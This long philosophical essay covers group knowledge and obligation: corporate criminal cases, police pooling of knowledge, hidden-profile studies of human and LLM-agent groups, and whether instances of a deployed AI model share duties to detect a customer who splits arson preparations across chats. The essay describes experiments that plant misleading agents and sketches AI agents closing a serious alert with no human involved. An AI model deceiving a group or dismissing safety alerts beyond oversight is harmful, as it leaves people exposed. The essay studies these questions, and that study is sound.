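Courts have been much more willing to add up knowledge than intent. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) review the cases in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* from the point of view of lawyers who advise companies. In their example, employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Employee B knows about a conflict but has never heard of the certificate. If courts add up what the two employees know, the company knew that it had made the statement and knew facts that made it false. Under *collective intent*, the company would also have lied, although neither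 A nor B did.

Courts have generally refused to attribute to a company an intent that no single employee had. A federal court in Pennsylvania held in 1990 that employees' knowledge can be aggregated but that specific intent cannot. The prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility accused of wilfully violating pipeline safety law, seemed for a while to go further. The prosecutor told the grand jury that it could base the charges on the actions of all the employees. In 2015 the judge refused to dismiss the indictment, reasoning that employees who knew of a duty and disregarded it might together show that the company had wilfully violated it. At trial, however, the judge told the jury that the company had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had.

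Nyquist and colleagues point out that the older cases behind the 2015 ruling had three things in common. The company had a positive duty under some regulation, "wilfully" covered reckless disregard or plain indifference, and the facts suggested deliberate disregard of the duty rather than an innocent mistake. The first matters for groups whose evidence is split among their members, because a company with a duty to report something, or to keep its pipelines safe, already has a reason to bring the relevant facts together.

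Prosecutors are also losing interest in the doctrine. In June 2025, a senior official at the US Department of Justice said that enforcement of the foreign bribery law should focus on individual misconduct rather than collective knowledge. In December, officials said that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution against a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge an individual. They allowed for exceptions, and Nyquist and colleagues advise companies to remain careful, because prosecutors may treat poor communication between departments as deliberate.

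### A company that took reasonable steps

The bank's objection about poor communication succeeded 23 years later in a civil case. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling radioactive material. It had promised to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any that arose. But it also worked for companies involved in a project to recycle such material, and one of its vice presidents sat on the board of a trade association for recyclers of radioactive metal. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly submit false claims for payment.

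The trial judge told the jury to treat the employees' knowledge as if it had been combined into "one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims, the jury could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. The jury decided for the government, and the company owed about $6.5 million in tripled damages plus penalties.

In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*, Tatel (2010) set this judgment aside and ordered a new trial. Under the Act, "knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but excludes negligence and honest mistakes. The instruction went beyond that definition by allowing the jury to find that SAIC knew its claims were false even if nobody there was aware of both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for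 conflicts.

He also answered the worry that companies will avoid liability by dividing up what they know. If a company's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, the government can use that structure as evidence of deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. If the government can't show either, the company isn't liable. Congress wanted to catch executives who insulate themselves from what their subordinates are doing, but it imposed only a "limited duty to inquire".

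This answer seems better than simply adding up what employees know, because it distinguishes a company that avoids information from one whose sensible precautions fail. It is close to the Group Justification Thesis. Under that thesis, ignorance excuses a group only if the group took reasonable steps to improve its evidence. The Act is more lenient, because a company that was merely careless about connecting two facts is not liable, even though its ignorance may be unjustified.

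Tatel distinguished the Bank of New England case partly because the proof of intent there had depended on particular employees. That fits the evidence about Murphy better than it fits the jury instruction, which also let the jury convict for the bank's indifference as an organisation. As in the Bank of New England case, the evidence may not have been very scattered. Some SAIC employees knew about both the promise to the Commission and the work for other companies, so a jury could have found that the company acted knowingly without combining what different employees knew.

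The appeals court upheld the part of the verdict that found SAIC had broken its contract and awarded the government $78. A company can break a promise to avoid conflicts of interest even if no one there knows about them. SAIC's conduct could therefore breach the contract whatever it knew, though its liability for fraud depended on its state of mind.

### What one police officer saw and another did not

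Adding up what employees know makes it easier to hold a company liable. In police cases, US courts must decide whether adding up what officers know can justify what they did. Police need reasonable suspicion to stop or frisk somebody and probable cause, a higher standard, to make an arrest. An officer who acts on a colleague's instruction can rely on what the colleague knows. Courts disagree about whether to add up the knowledge of officers who are working together but have not told each other what they have seen.

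One night in March 2009, two officers in Richmond, Virginia, were looking into an anonymous report of gunfire when they met four young men. Officer Fries noticed a small bulge in Tyerail Massenburg's jacket pocket but did not mention it to Officer Gaines. Gaines asked to frisk Massenburg, who refused, avoided eye contact and stood a foot or two away from his friends. Gaines frisked him anyway and felt a gun at his waist, not in the jacket.

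In *United States v. Massenburg* (Davis, 2011), the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states held that the frisk was unlawful. Gaines did not know enough to have reasonable suspicion, and the court would not add the bulge that only Fries had seen. Courts exclude evidence from unlawful searches to discourage such searches. If officers could benefit from anything a colleague had noticed, an officer without good grounds might search someone and hope that a colleague's observation would later justify the search. Davis also questioned whether courts would pool facts that favoured the suspect. The same court had recently refused to attribute such facts to officers when they had not been communicated.

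Massachusetts courts took the opposite view for decades. If police officers were working together, the courts added up what the officers knew, even without evidence that they had communicated. In a 2013 case, the state's highest court credited an officer with a colleague's knowledge that somebody had just bought drugs, although the colleague had not passed it on.

That court changed its rule in Gaziano (2023), in *Commonwealth v. Privette*. After an armed robbery in Boston, an officer called Doherty stopped a man one street away. Another officer, Dwan, had already reported over the radio that a nearby road was empty. A third, Lopez, had also found nobody in the area he was searching, but there was no evidence that he had told anyone. The lower appeals court had credited Doherty with what both colleagues had seen. Under the new rule, the officers must be in close and continuous communication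 about a joint investigation, and the one who makes the stop must know at least some of the critical facts. Dwan's radio report can count on this test, but Lopez's silent observation can't. (The stop was lawful either way.)

The officer who makes the stop still doesn't need to know everything the others know, so some pooling remains. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, similarly allows probable cause to rest on officers' collective knowledge if they have had "some degree of communication".

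One can hold that pooled evidence counts against a group without holding that it justifies what a member does. Suppose Eve had ordered emergency measures on a whim, having studied nothing relevant, while two colleagues kept the two findings to themselves. The pooled evidence would have supported her order, but she would have had no good reason to give it. Gaines was in this position with respect to the bulge. When an act intrudes on somebody else, it seems fair to demand that the person who does it has adequate grounds, or is acting on instructions from someone who has them.

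### Judging how a firm handles information

Lackey rejects the idea that a company knows the sum of what its employees know. One reason is that she holds, in The Philosophers' Magazine, that a group is justified in believing something only if some of its members are. If bank employees A, B and C each know one facet of a reporting requirement, but none of them is justified in believing that the requirement exists, then the bank is not justified in believing it either. The bank could still be at fault, since Lackey allows that a group may be responsible for something because it *should have known*.

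Functionalists such as Brown don't accept this requirement, but they should also reject adding up what employees know, because facts that no person or system has combined do not guide what the company does.

In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis (2019) makes a similar point about individuals. Suppose someone hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and asks whether you have at least five dollars. You have all the information you need, but you don't know the answer until you add the amounts and get $4.94. Under respondeat superior, information spread across several employees never counts as the company's knowledge, which gives the company a reason to spread it. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, all of it might count, including facts that no sensible company would have connected.

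He proposes a sliding test with two factors. *Effort* is how hard it would have been for the company to manage the information properly, and *obviousness* is how well similar companies would have handled the same information. A company more readily counts as knowing something if it could have put the facts together easily and its peers would have done so. This is much like asking whether the evidence was reachable. On this test, the brake-pad company whose managers ignored a failing message system would probably count as having known about the cracks, because most manufacturers can get a safety memo to the people who approve their products.

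The comparison with peers is a weakness because a whole industry can be careless. In the Mount Erebus case, other airlines reportedly had the same informal way of telling pilots about route changes. If all of them would have missed the change, the information would not count as obvious, even if a simple checklist would have caught it. The low effort needed to find the information might make up for this, but then the result would depend mostly on effort. It is also odd to say that a company *knew* something because it could easily have found it out. In the coin example, you didn't know the answer even though you could have done the sum in seconds.

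An earlier article by Diamantis, *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016), proposes instead that jurors look at the company as a whole and infer its state of mind from its conduct and circumstances, as they do with a human defendant. They would not have to find a guilty employee or add up what each employee knew. For the Bank of New England, they could consider 31 unreported withdrawals by a favoured customer alongside the bank's own memos about reporting. The think-tank behaved exactly like an organisation that had no idea an outbreak was coming, so the natural inference is that it didn't know.

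This method gives sensible results in both cases, but jurors would also need evidence about how a company came to be ignorant, in case it had withheld worrying results from its managers. They might also infer a plan where there was none, since a large company's departments can produce a pattern that nobody intended.

### What liability shows about obligation

A court can have good reasons to say that a company knew something even if, strictly speaking, it didn't. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that two departments will each hold half of a warning, and that the public will suffer $1 million of harm if nobody connects the halves. A reporting system that costs $20,000 a year would catch four out of five such warnings, preventing an average of $40,000 of harm a year, so the company should have it. But under respondeat superior, the company pays nothing when the warning is split,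 so it has no financial reason to buy the system.

Now suppose the court adds up the departments' knowledge and fines the company $1 million whenever the harm occurs. Without the system, the company would pay an average of $50,000 a year in fines. With it, average fines fall to $10,000 and the total cost, including the system, is $30,000, so the company buys the system. This is a good argument for the legal rule, and it doesn't depend on whether the company really knows what its departments have failed to connect.

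If the system instead costs $60,000 a year, more than the harm it prevents, the company will do better to pay the occasional fine. The rule then makes the company pay for harm that it had no good way to avoid. We might accept this as a way of making businesses bear the costs of their activities, but the fine doesn't show that the company ought to have connected the facts.

The rule can even encourage ignorance. If the company closes one of the two departments, it never has both halves of the warning and never pays the fine, but the public suffers the same harm. Diamantis notes that real companies face such mixed incentives, because the audits that help them prevent crimes can also give them the knowledge that makes their conduct criminal. A rule that is too broad may also push companies into wasteful precautions. By one count he cites, JPMorgan had three times as many compliance officers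 as the FBI had agents.

The law can also exclude evidence that a group plainly has. In an example Lackey discusses in The Philosophers' Magazine, every member of a jury has heard reliable hearsay that the defendant fled the scene with blood on his clothes, but the judge has ruled it inadmissible. On the remaining evidence, the jury should find him innocent. The rules of evidence limit what the jury may use for its verdict, for purposes such as a fair trial. They would be a poor guide to what the jurors ought to believe after hearing the hearsay, or to whether they should let the defendant look after their children.

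An acquittal is no more reliable as a guide to moral obligation than a conviction. SAIC could have been negligent about its conflicts and still had a complete defence to the fraud claim, because Congress chose not to punish negligence under that Act. Corporate liability also requires a company, and John and Eve, as a pair, have no employees or assets. A court therefore could not use the collective knowledge doctrine to combine what they know, whatever the two of them together ought to have done.

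## How well people and AI agents combine evidence they hold separately

A group is easier to criticise for failing to connect two facts if it could readily have connected them. De Haan stipulates that the group in Outbreak could have done so, and a court may simply assume the same about a company. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested how readily groups connect facts by using *hidden profiles*, tasks in which members can find the right answer only by combining facts they hold separately. More recently, computer scientists have given such tasks to groups of AI agents.

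### How a hidden profile works

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, describe a task in which four agents must choose where to evacuate a village. They can go to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by a driveway or on foot. All four know that West City's hotels have supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, that the school on North Hill lacks privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails there. Each agent also has one fact that the others lack:

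- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire rule out the tunnel. That leaves the driveway to North Hill, which at first looked like the worst choice.

Nobody tells the group members that their information differs. They first vote without talking, then discuss the decision, then vote again. The experimenters also give all the facts to other participants and ask them the same question. If these participants usually get it right, the task isn't too hard, and any shortfall in the groups comes from splitting the facts.

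### What people do

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, introduced the design with a simulated political caucus. Members discussed the candidates after reading incomplete descriptions slanted against the best one. Stasser and Titus proposed that people mostly discuss what they all know and what supports the choice they already prefer. If so, discussion will tend to confirm the group's mistake.

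Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 studies in 2012. According to the summary in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), groups talked much more about facts that everyone had than about facts that only one member had, and they solved far fewer hidden profiles than groups with complete information.

Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of the groups' decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

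Li and colleagues ran three tasks, including the evacuation, with 24 groups of four people, who chatted online for 15 minutes and earned money for a right answer. Before the discussion, 12.5% of votes were right, and afterwards 38.5% were. Among people who had all the facts from the start, 60.4% were right. Discussion therefore closed a little over half of the accuracy gap between people who began with some of the facts and people who began with all of them. But about four in ten people with all the facts still chose wrongly, so better sharing alone could not have eliminated the errors.

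### What AI agents do

On the same three tasks, discussion raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents from 0.8% to 23.3% when the facts were split among them. Single agents with all the facts scored 73.3%, so discussion recovered less than a third of the accuracy lost by splitting the facts.

Li and colleagues then built HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks. They wrote three by hand, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 write 200 more, of which they kept 57. A task qualified only if GPT-4.1 agents got it right at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when the facts were split among them and they had no discussion.

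Across 15 models, groups of agents that each held only some of the facts averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents given all the facts averaged 80.7%. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% in groups and 98.1% alone with all the facts. Groups of GPT-5-Nano agents did not improve after discussion. Models that did well alone did not reliably do well in groups.

In the weaker groups, one agent would propose East Town and the others would agree before the group had shared its private facts. Agents in the better groups more often said that a fact was new to them and asked what else was missing. The instructions limited each message to a sentence or two, but an agent with one private fact could still have stated it in its first message.

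Talking for longer did not reliably help. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups did best after 15 rounds and worse after 20. Adding members seemed to hurt, since discussion improved accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. (The larger groups had only five tasks, and different ones, so the size of this effect is uncertain.)

### Facts that nobody mentions

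To find out whether the agents were failing to share facts or failing to reason about them, Li and colleagues made each agent put all its information into its first message. They compared this with several gentler remedies on 18 tasks:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
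| Every agent reveals everything at once | 92.6% | 98.2% |

So these agents could nearly always draw the right conclusion once they had the facts. The structured exchange doesn't require any agent to know that the information is split. For two rounds, each agent gives one or two relevant facts and a reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Each then sums up the strongest evidence and what is still uncertain, and votes.

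Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was less effective, bringing their accuracy to 46.7% on three tasks. Making one of the four agents argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on those tasks from 23.3% to 49.2%, but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups of people with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more personal conflict.

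Agents can also make the mistake of sharing opinions when they need to share evidence, as in Hedden's urn example. In a case from Chu and Shen's *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), one agent knows which of two equally likely connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. They can find out whether the types match by telling each other what they know, but not by exchanging their 50% estimates of a match. In a more complicated version with 60 cases, combining the agents' probabilities by the best available formula gave 44 right answers, while sharing the specifications gave 60.

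Combining agents' probabilities is sometimes as good as combining their evidence. If three agents each read a different sensor on a machine, and the sensors' errors are independent, the formula gives exactly the probability that someone with all the readings should assign.

### Dissent that nobody voices

An agent may also hide its disagreement. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of five agents a hiring decision in which the better candidate was the one with more positive findings. A shared briefing contained three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. An ordinary agent also had one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so it saw four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger. But if five ordinary agents, each with different private findings, pooled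 them, they would have eleven findings for the stronger candidate and eight for the weaker.

In each of three rounds, every agent publicly recommends a candidate and may share one finding. Each agent also gives a private answer in response to a separate query. Mansuri and colleagues count an agent as withholding if its previous private answer differed from the visible majority's but it now publicly backs the majority.

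Their mathematical model uses three quantities. An agent that disagrees with the majority withholds with probability *c*. If it withholds, it also adopts the majority's answer privately with probability *a*. The net rate at which agents who speak openly correct themselves after seeing dissent is *γ*. When nearly everyone is wrong, the few agents who are right increase in number only if this factor is above 1:

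1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*

The correct minority can therefore grow only if *c* is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*), which is about 0.55 when *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6. With those values, the factor is 1.16 at *c* = 0.4, so the minority can grow and win the others over. At *c* = 0.7 the factor is 0.83, and the minority dies out.

With real models, teams gained less from discussion the further their withholding rose above the threshold. This held on the hiring task, HiddenBench and a set of medical diagnoses, but was unclear on a fourth set of questions. Telling agents that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement reduced withholding. Surprisingly, turning off the models' step-by-step reasoning also helped. Reasoning models were quicker to adopt the majority's answer, and they tended to share findings that supported their own choice and withhold the rest.

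In a follow-up with four models, making agents always side with the majority nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. But making them always state their own view helped only GPT-4o-mini, an older model. The other three already gave the same answers in public as in private, so they had little hidden dissent to reveal. For models like these, which facts they share probably matters more.

### Questions that nobody asks

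Someone who holds a fact often can't tell that it matters, as with the porter who heard the humming fridge. A question from the person who needs the fact can then draw it out when a general duty to share cannot. Chu and Shen tested this with one agent that knew an error code and another that had the repair manual. When messages were limited to 64 tokens (short pieces of text), the agent with the manual could answer all 100 cases correctly if it heard the code first. If it had to send what it could without knowing the code, the agent that read its message got 74 right.

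The advantage disappeared when the agents could compress the whole manual into one short message. It also disappeared for a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, because in 32 of 50 exchanges the model left out the code it was supposed to ask about.

Members who want evidence from others need some idea of whom to ask. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* notes that groups coordinate better when members know who has access to which expertise. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) use a controller that reads the discussion, tracks how confident the agents are, and decides who should speak next and what to ask them for. It might ask the quietest agent for a new fact, or ask one who disagrees to explain why. It does not supply facts or answers itself.

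When this controller followed fixed rules, 12 models averaged 83% on HiddenBench, compared with 26% when the agents took turns. Performance fell most when the controller could no longer draw out an agent who had said little. The controller's average was also higher than the 70% scored by agents who had all the facts but did not discuss them. That comparison may not be fair, because the controller's scores appear to be fractions of 45 tasks and the others fractions of all 65.

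### Conclusions that do not follow

Having all the facts doesn't guarantee using them well. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, distinguish discussing information from processing it, and hold that a group can do either too little or in a biased way. Chu and Shen found a mild case of poor processing in Qwen3.5-27B. With a complete manual of 1,024 entries, it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and it answered all 25 correctly when given more room to reason.

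Repetition can also mislead, as with the rumour that all four food inspectors had heard. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) therefore recommends that a group's shared memory not present the number of agents who stated a fact as support for it unless those agents had independent sources.

A group can also reach the right answer while holding false information. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split reliable descriptions of patients and disasters among several agents, then added false claims to both the shared information and one agent's private information. Across seven models and three sets of cases, groups on average answered the question correctly 64.7% of the time, but identified the misleading agent only 14.3% of the time and scored 43.1% on reconstructing the true facts.

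Groups could reach the right answer while still holding false information because the question often didn't depend on it. Wan and colleagues took 100 medical cases in which this had happened and asked for a broader plan of diagnosis and treatment. In 43 of them, the plan conflicted with one based on the true facts. Right answers are therefore weak evidence that a group has pooled its information properly.

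Their remedy is to compare the agents' private evidence and use the trustworthy part to check each shared claim before answering. On one set of medical cases, this raised GPT-5's score for reconstructing the facts from 33.2% to 78.7%. Its accuracy on the original question rose only from 86.2% to 88.9%, so measuring final answers alone would have missed most of the improvement.

### Which models these results cover

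| Study | Models used as agents |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro |
| Babu and colleagues | 12 models, including Qwen3, Llama-3.1, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-v4 |
| Wan and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3.5-Flash and three Qwen3 models |
| Mansuri and colleagues | Nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B |
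| Chu and Shen | Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-E4B |

Newer models still have trouble without help. DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored 95.4% on HiddenBench with all the facts and 43.1% when its agents took turns, and the rule-based controller raised its score to 100%. Mansuri and colleagues found large gains from discussion on HiddenBench, but they told each agent that the others held private facts, and the original experiment did not. None of the main results covers GPT-6, Gemini 4 or any Claude model, so the 30.1% average is not an estimate for the strongest models of late 2026.

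### AI facilitators for human groups

An AI model can also help people to pool what they know. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, asked 281 groups of five to choose a city for a sporting event. Counting one point for each good fact about a city and minus one for each bad fact, the cities scored as follows:

| Facts counted | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
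|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Any one member's | 1 or 2 | 3 | 1 or 2 |

Some groups had GPT-4o as a facilitator. It had no information about the cities, but it encouraged quiet members to speak and kept track of pros and cons. These groups mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator. Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of the facilitated groups and 39% of the others.

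Yet only 23% of the groups with the AI facilitator chose Eldoron, against 31% of those without one, a difference that could be due to chance. In 63% of the AI-assisted groups, the facts that came up would have favoured Eldoron if the members had scored them as in the table. Many groups therefore discussed enough evidence to favour Eldoron but still chose another city. Their members seemed to give more weight to what they heard about Myloria, the city that had looked best at the start.

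Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success with 138 groups of three choosing a job candidate. Their facilitator, GPT-5, was not told who the best candidate was. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when a group seemed to agree too fast. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of groups with the facilitator and 32.6% of groups without it.

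The result was the same whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. But only the groups it addressed together disclosed significantly more private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 rather than 1.7.

Several differences might explain why only one of the two facilitators improved decisions. GPT-5 is a newer model, it intervened when it judged that this would help rather than every 90 seconds, and it challenged early agreement. Córdova and colleagues also told participants to identify the best candidate by counting "exceptional" ratings, whereas the people choosing a city had to weigh the facts themselves. Some of the gain may also have come from getting members to agree, because facilitation made unanimous votes more common and a group counted as successful only if its vote was unanimous.

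### When pooling was open to the group

The ability principle limits a group's obligations to what it can do, and a group that usually fails at something may still be able to do it. The GPT-4.1 agents that scored 3.7% had the evidence between them, a channel for sharing it, and enough reasoning skill to score 92.6%, so they only had to tell each other what they knew. Their facts were reachable by any sensible standard. Their habit of agreeing too early didn't make pooling impossible, just as the food inspectors' habit of silence doesn't.

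The experimenters came up with the better procedure, which matters if the agents could not have found or followed it themselves. The structured exchange is simple enough for a group to adopt without help, and people run meetings that way. The controller is harder to adopt because it needs regular reports of every agent's confidence and may have to try out several interventions before choosing one. If nothing simpler would have worked, whoever could install the controller could have pooled the evidence, but the agents in the discussion could not.

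Some procedures make success impossible. Two agents who may exchange only probabilities can't find out whether the connectors match, however conscientious they are, unless they can change the rule or get someone else to change it in time.

Full disclosure also works best when each member holds little information, as in the evacuation, where each agent had one private fact. It would not have helped the manager who already had more messages than she could read, so success in a group of four does not show that a large company could have done the same.

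The human results suggest that a group may be able to share its facts but not reliably draw the right conclusion from them. The people choosing a city could have told each other more, but it is less clear that they would then have picked Eldoron. De Haan's stipulation that the inference in Outbreak is not too difficult is therefore important. Without it, we could still say that John and Eve ought to have shared their findings, but we would need another reason to think that sharing them would have led anyone to raise the alarm.

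## Who is obligated when the members are AI instances

The AI agents in HiddenBench could talk to each other, but most running copies of a commercial model never do. An *instance* is one running copy with its own context, meaning the text of its conversation and the results of any tools it uses. A *fleet* is all the instances that an organisation runs at the same time. Someone who opens four chats with a company's assistant usually gets four instances, none with access to the other three conversations.

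The customer in the earlier example asked one copy of a model about a common solvent, another about a timer circuit and a third about when a certain building is full. In an extended version of the example, the customer also asks a fourth copy how maintenance crews take smoke alarms offline, and the four chats are spread over a week. Together the requests look like preparations for arson, but nobody notices, and the building burns.

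If something ought to have stopped this, the candidates are one of the instances, the instances together, a system that coordinates them (if there is one), and the company that developed the model or offers it to customers.

### What copies of one model have in common

Every instance of a model has the same *weights*, the numbers set during training, but each instance has its own context. The request for solvent enters only the context of the instance that receives it. Unless the developer later trains on that conversation, the request doesn't change the weights, so it has no effect on the instance that explains the timer, just as a note written in one copy of a handbook doesn't appear in another. When people say that "the model" knew about all four requests, as they sometimes do, they are describing it like a person who held four conversations and could remember each one during the next.

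Instances with identical weights tend to respond alike to similar contexts, so an instance that would record a suspicious request has good reason to expect the others to do the same. The food inspectors had no such assurance about their colleagues. However, if one instance overlooks a type of clue, the others probably will too.

### Three ways to run a fleet

How much of the pooled evidence is reachable depends on how the company runs its fleet:

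- With *isolated chats*, each instance has only its own conversation, and the company keeps no record.
- With a *shared memory or coordinator*, instances write to a common store or report to a program that can combine what they send.
- With *searchable logs*, the chats are isolated from each other, but the company can search them afterwards.

Suppose ten million customers use the assistant each month. Ten of them are planning arson and make all four requests. Each request also comes from 2% of the other customers, for innocent reasons, and making one request does not make an innocent customer more likely to make another.

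| Requests that somebody can connect to one customer | Innocent customers who match | Arsonists who match | Chance that a match is an arsonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular request | 200,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| Two | 4,000 | 10 | 0.25% |
| Three | 80 | 10 | 11% |
| All four | 1.6 | 10 | 86% |

These numbers make the search look better than it is, because building contractors might well make all four requests. Still, a person could look through a few hundred accounts a month, whereas 200,000 would be too many for anyone.

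If the chats are isolated, each clue disappears with its conversation, so nobody can put together the evidence that points to arson. If the instances share a memory, the fourth can find the other three requests before it says anything about smoke alarms. If only the company can search the logs, and it does so monthly, it may not find the requests until after the fire.

The customer could also use four apps, each from a different *deployer* (a company that builds a service on another company's model). Each deployer would then have one clue. Only the model's developer could combine the clues, and only if its contracts let it keep the conversations and it can tell the same person had them all.

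### What to tell a coordinator

A coordinator may have less evidence than the instances that report to it. Suppose each instance sends only its estimate of the probability that something is wrong. As with the sensors in Chu and Shen's experiments, this loses nothing if the clues are independent once we know whether something is wrong, and if the coordinator corrects for information that all the reports share.

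The food inspectors' clues have this form. Each inspector would report odds of contamination of 5 to 99. Averaging the four reports gives the same odds. Multiplying them gives odds of about 1 to 150,000, which is far too low because it counts the rarity of contaminated batches four times. Removing three of those counts gives 625 to 99, the correct answer. But this works only if the inspectors report low probabilities. If they report only when they are at least 10% confident, the coordinator receives no reports.

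In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, each of two agents has a noisy sensor reading and one digit of a code, and the digits are informative only as a pair. Even perfectly accurate probability reports leave out what each digit would contribute to the pair. In nine versions of the task, the larger of their two main models lost almost exactly as much accuracy as information theory predicts. An instance should therefore tell the coordinator what the customer asked for, not only that the request seemed fine.

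### What each candidate could answer for

List proposes three conditions for being fit to be held responsible:

- *Moral agency*: the agent can judge what is right and wrong, and respond to those judgements.
- *Knowledge*: it has the information it needs to judge its options, or reasonable access to that information.
- *Control*: it has the control it needs to choose between them.

An instance that sees only its own chat has one ordinary request to go on. It has some control, since it can answer, decline or ask what the information is for, but it fails the knowledge condition. We can therefore excuse it without deciding whether it is a moral agent.

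That question is harder to avoid when an instance helps with something obviously criminal. List treats moral agency as an empirical matter that may differ from system to system, and in 2021 he did not claim that any existing system had it. Today's models discuss whether a request is wrong and often change their answer when given a good reason. This resembles what Philip Pettit calls conversability, which List considers important for moral agency. Sceptics think the models produce the right words without understanding what makes an act wrong. If the sceptics are right, an instance that helps a criminal is defective, like a smoke detector that fails to sound in a fire, and its developer should repair or withdraw the model.

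Blaming an instance would be awkward because it may have stopped running before anyone discovers what it did. Another copy could produce an apology, but it had no part in the original conversation.

Four isolated instances are an unorganised group, and a worse candidate for a joint obligation than John and Eve. The two scientists could have discovered the danger by talking, but the instances cannot communicate. They may not even run at the same time, since the conversation about solvent can end days before the one about smoke alarms begins. The instances therefore have no joint obligation to prevent the fire on any account that requires members to be able to find out what they should do together.

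If the instances can exchange messages, their position is much closer to John and Eve's. But accounts such as Björnsson's and Aas's derive a group's obligation from what we can demand of its members. If no instance is a moral agent, we can't make moral demands of any of them, so we can't derive an obligation for the group in this way.

A coordinating program that reads the instances' shared memory, aims to prevent misuse and can halt a conversation is a better candidate for the obligation than the memory itself. The program meets List's conditions for being an agent, whereas the memory only stores information. List suggests that group agents are AI systems whose hardware is social. If so, it seems that AI instances could in principle be members of a group agent.

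To be blamed, a group agent must also be morally competent, which de Haan takes to mean that it can generally grasp moral reasons, relate them to its available evidence and control its actions accordingly. A coordinator that only counts matching keywords can't grasp moral reasons, however much evidence it has. De Haan adds that we can hold designers responsible for what a group agent does if they made it amoral from the start.

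The company is the only candidate that can change the arrangement, by keeping logs, building a coordinator or hiring people to read alerts. A company can be to blame if any group can. List also thinks individuals can be responsible for what an AI system does if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it.

But a company may be a mixed group, with AI agents doing jobs that people used to do. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, argues that such a group is culpable for an action only if it could bring its grasp of moral matters to bear on that action. He assumes, for now, that only the human members supply this grasp, so people must play an appropriate role in bringing the action about. (Philosophers are still working on the problem. The programme for an Oxford workshop in July 2025, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective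 Agency*, opens with his talk on whether mixed groups can be blameworthy.)

Suppose AI agents read the alerts, decide which ones matter and close the rest, with no person involved. On Storrs-Fox's view, the company may not be culpable when the agents close the alert about the arsonist. A company could then apparently escape blame by removing people from its safety work. The natural reply is to trace the failure back to an earlier decision, as de Haan does for companies that lose moral competence by reorganising themselves. People decided to leave nobody in charge of the alerts, and they could foresee that the agents might miss a serious one.

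Blaming only the company's human staff would not always work either. Storrs-Fox points out that the left-handed members of a university are not a group agent, because only the university as a whole coordinates them. Replacing all the right-handers with AI agents would not make the left-handers a group agent. The same argument counts against treating a company's AI instances as a separate agent when only the company coordinates them.

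### What each owes when every instance has one clue

Readers who think an instance can't have obligations can take "the instance ought to report" to mean that its developer ought to build it to report.

*If the instances can report,* what they should report depends on who or what receives it. If every instance told the company's staff each time it received one of the four requests, the staff would get about 800,000 reports a month, nearly all of them about innocent customers, so no instance is obligated to send one. But adding a line to a shared memory that software can search takes almost no effort, so an instance with that option should record the request. The fourth instance should also check the memory before it explains how to take smoke alarms offline, since that request is risky enough to justify a quick search. When it finds the other three requests, it should decline and alert a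 person.

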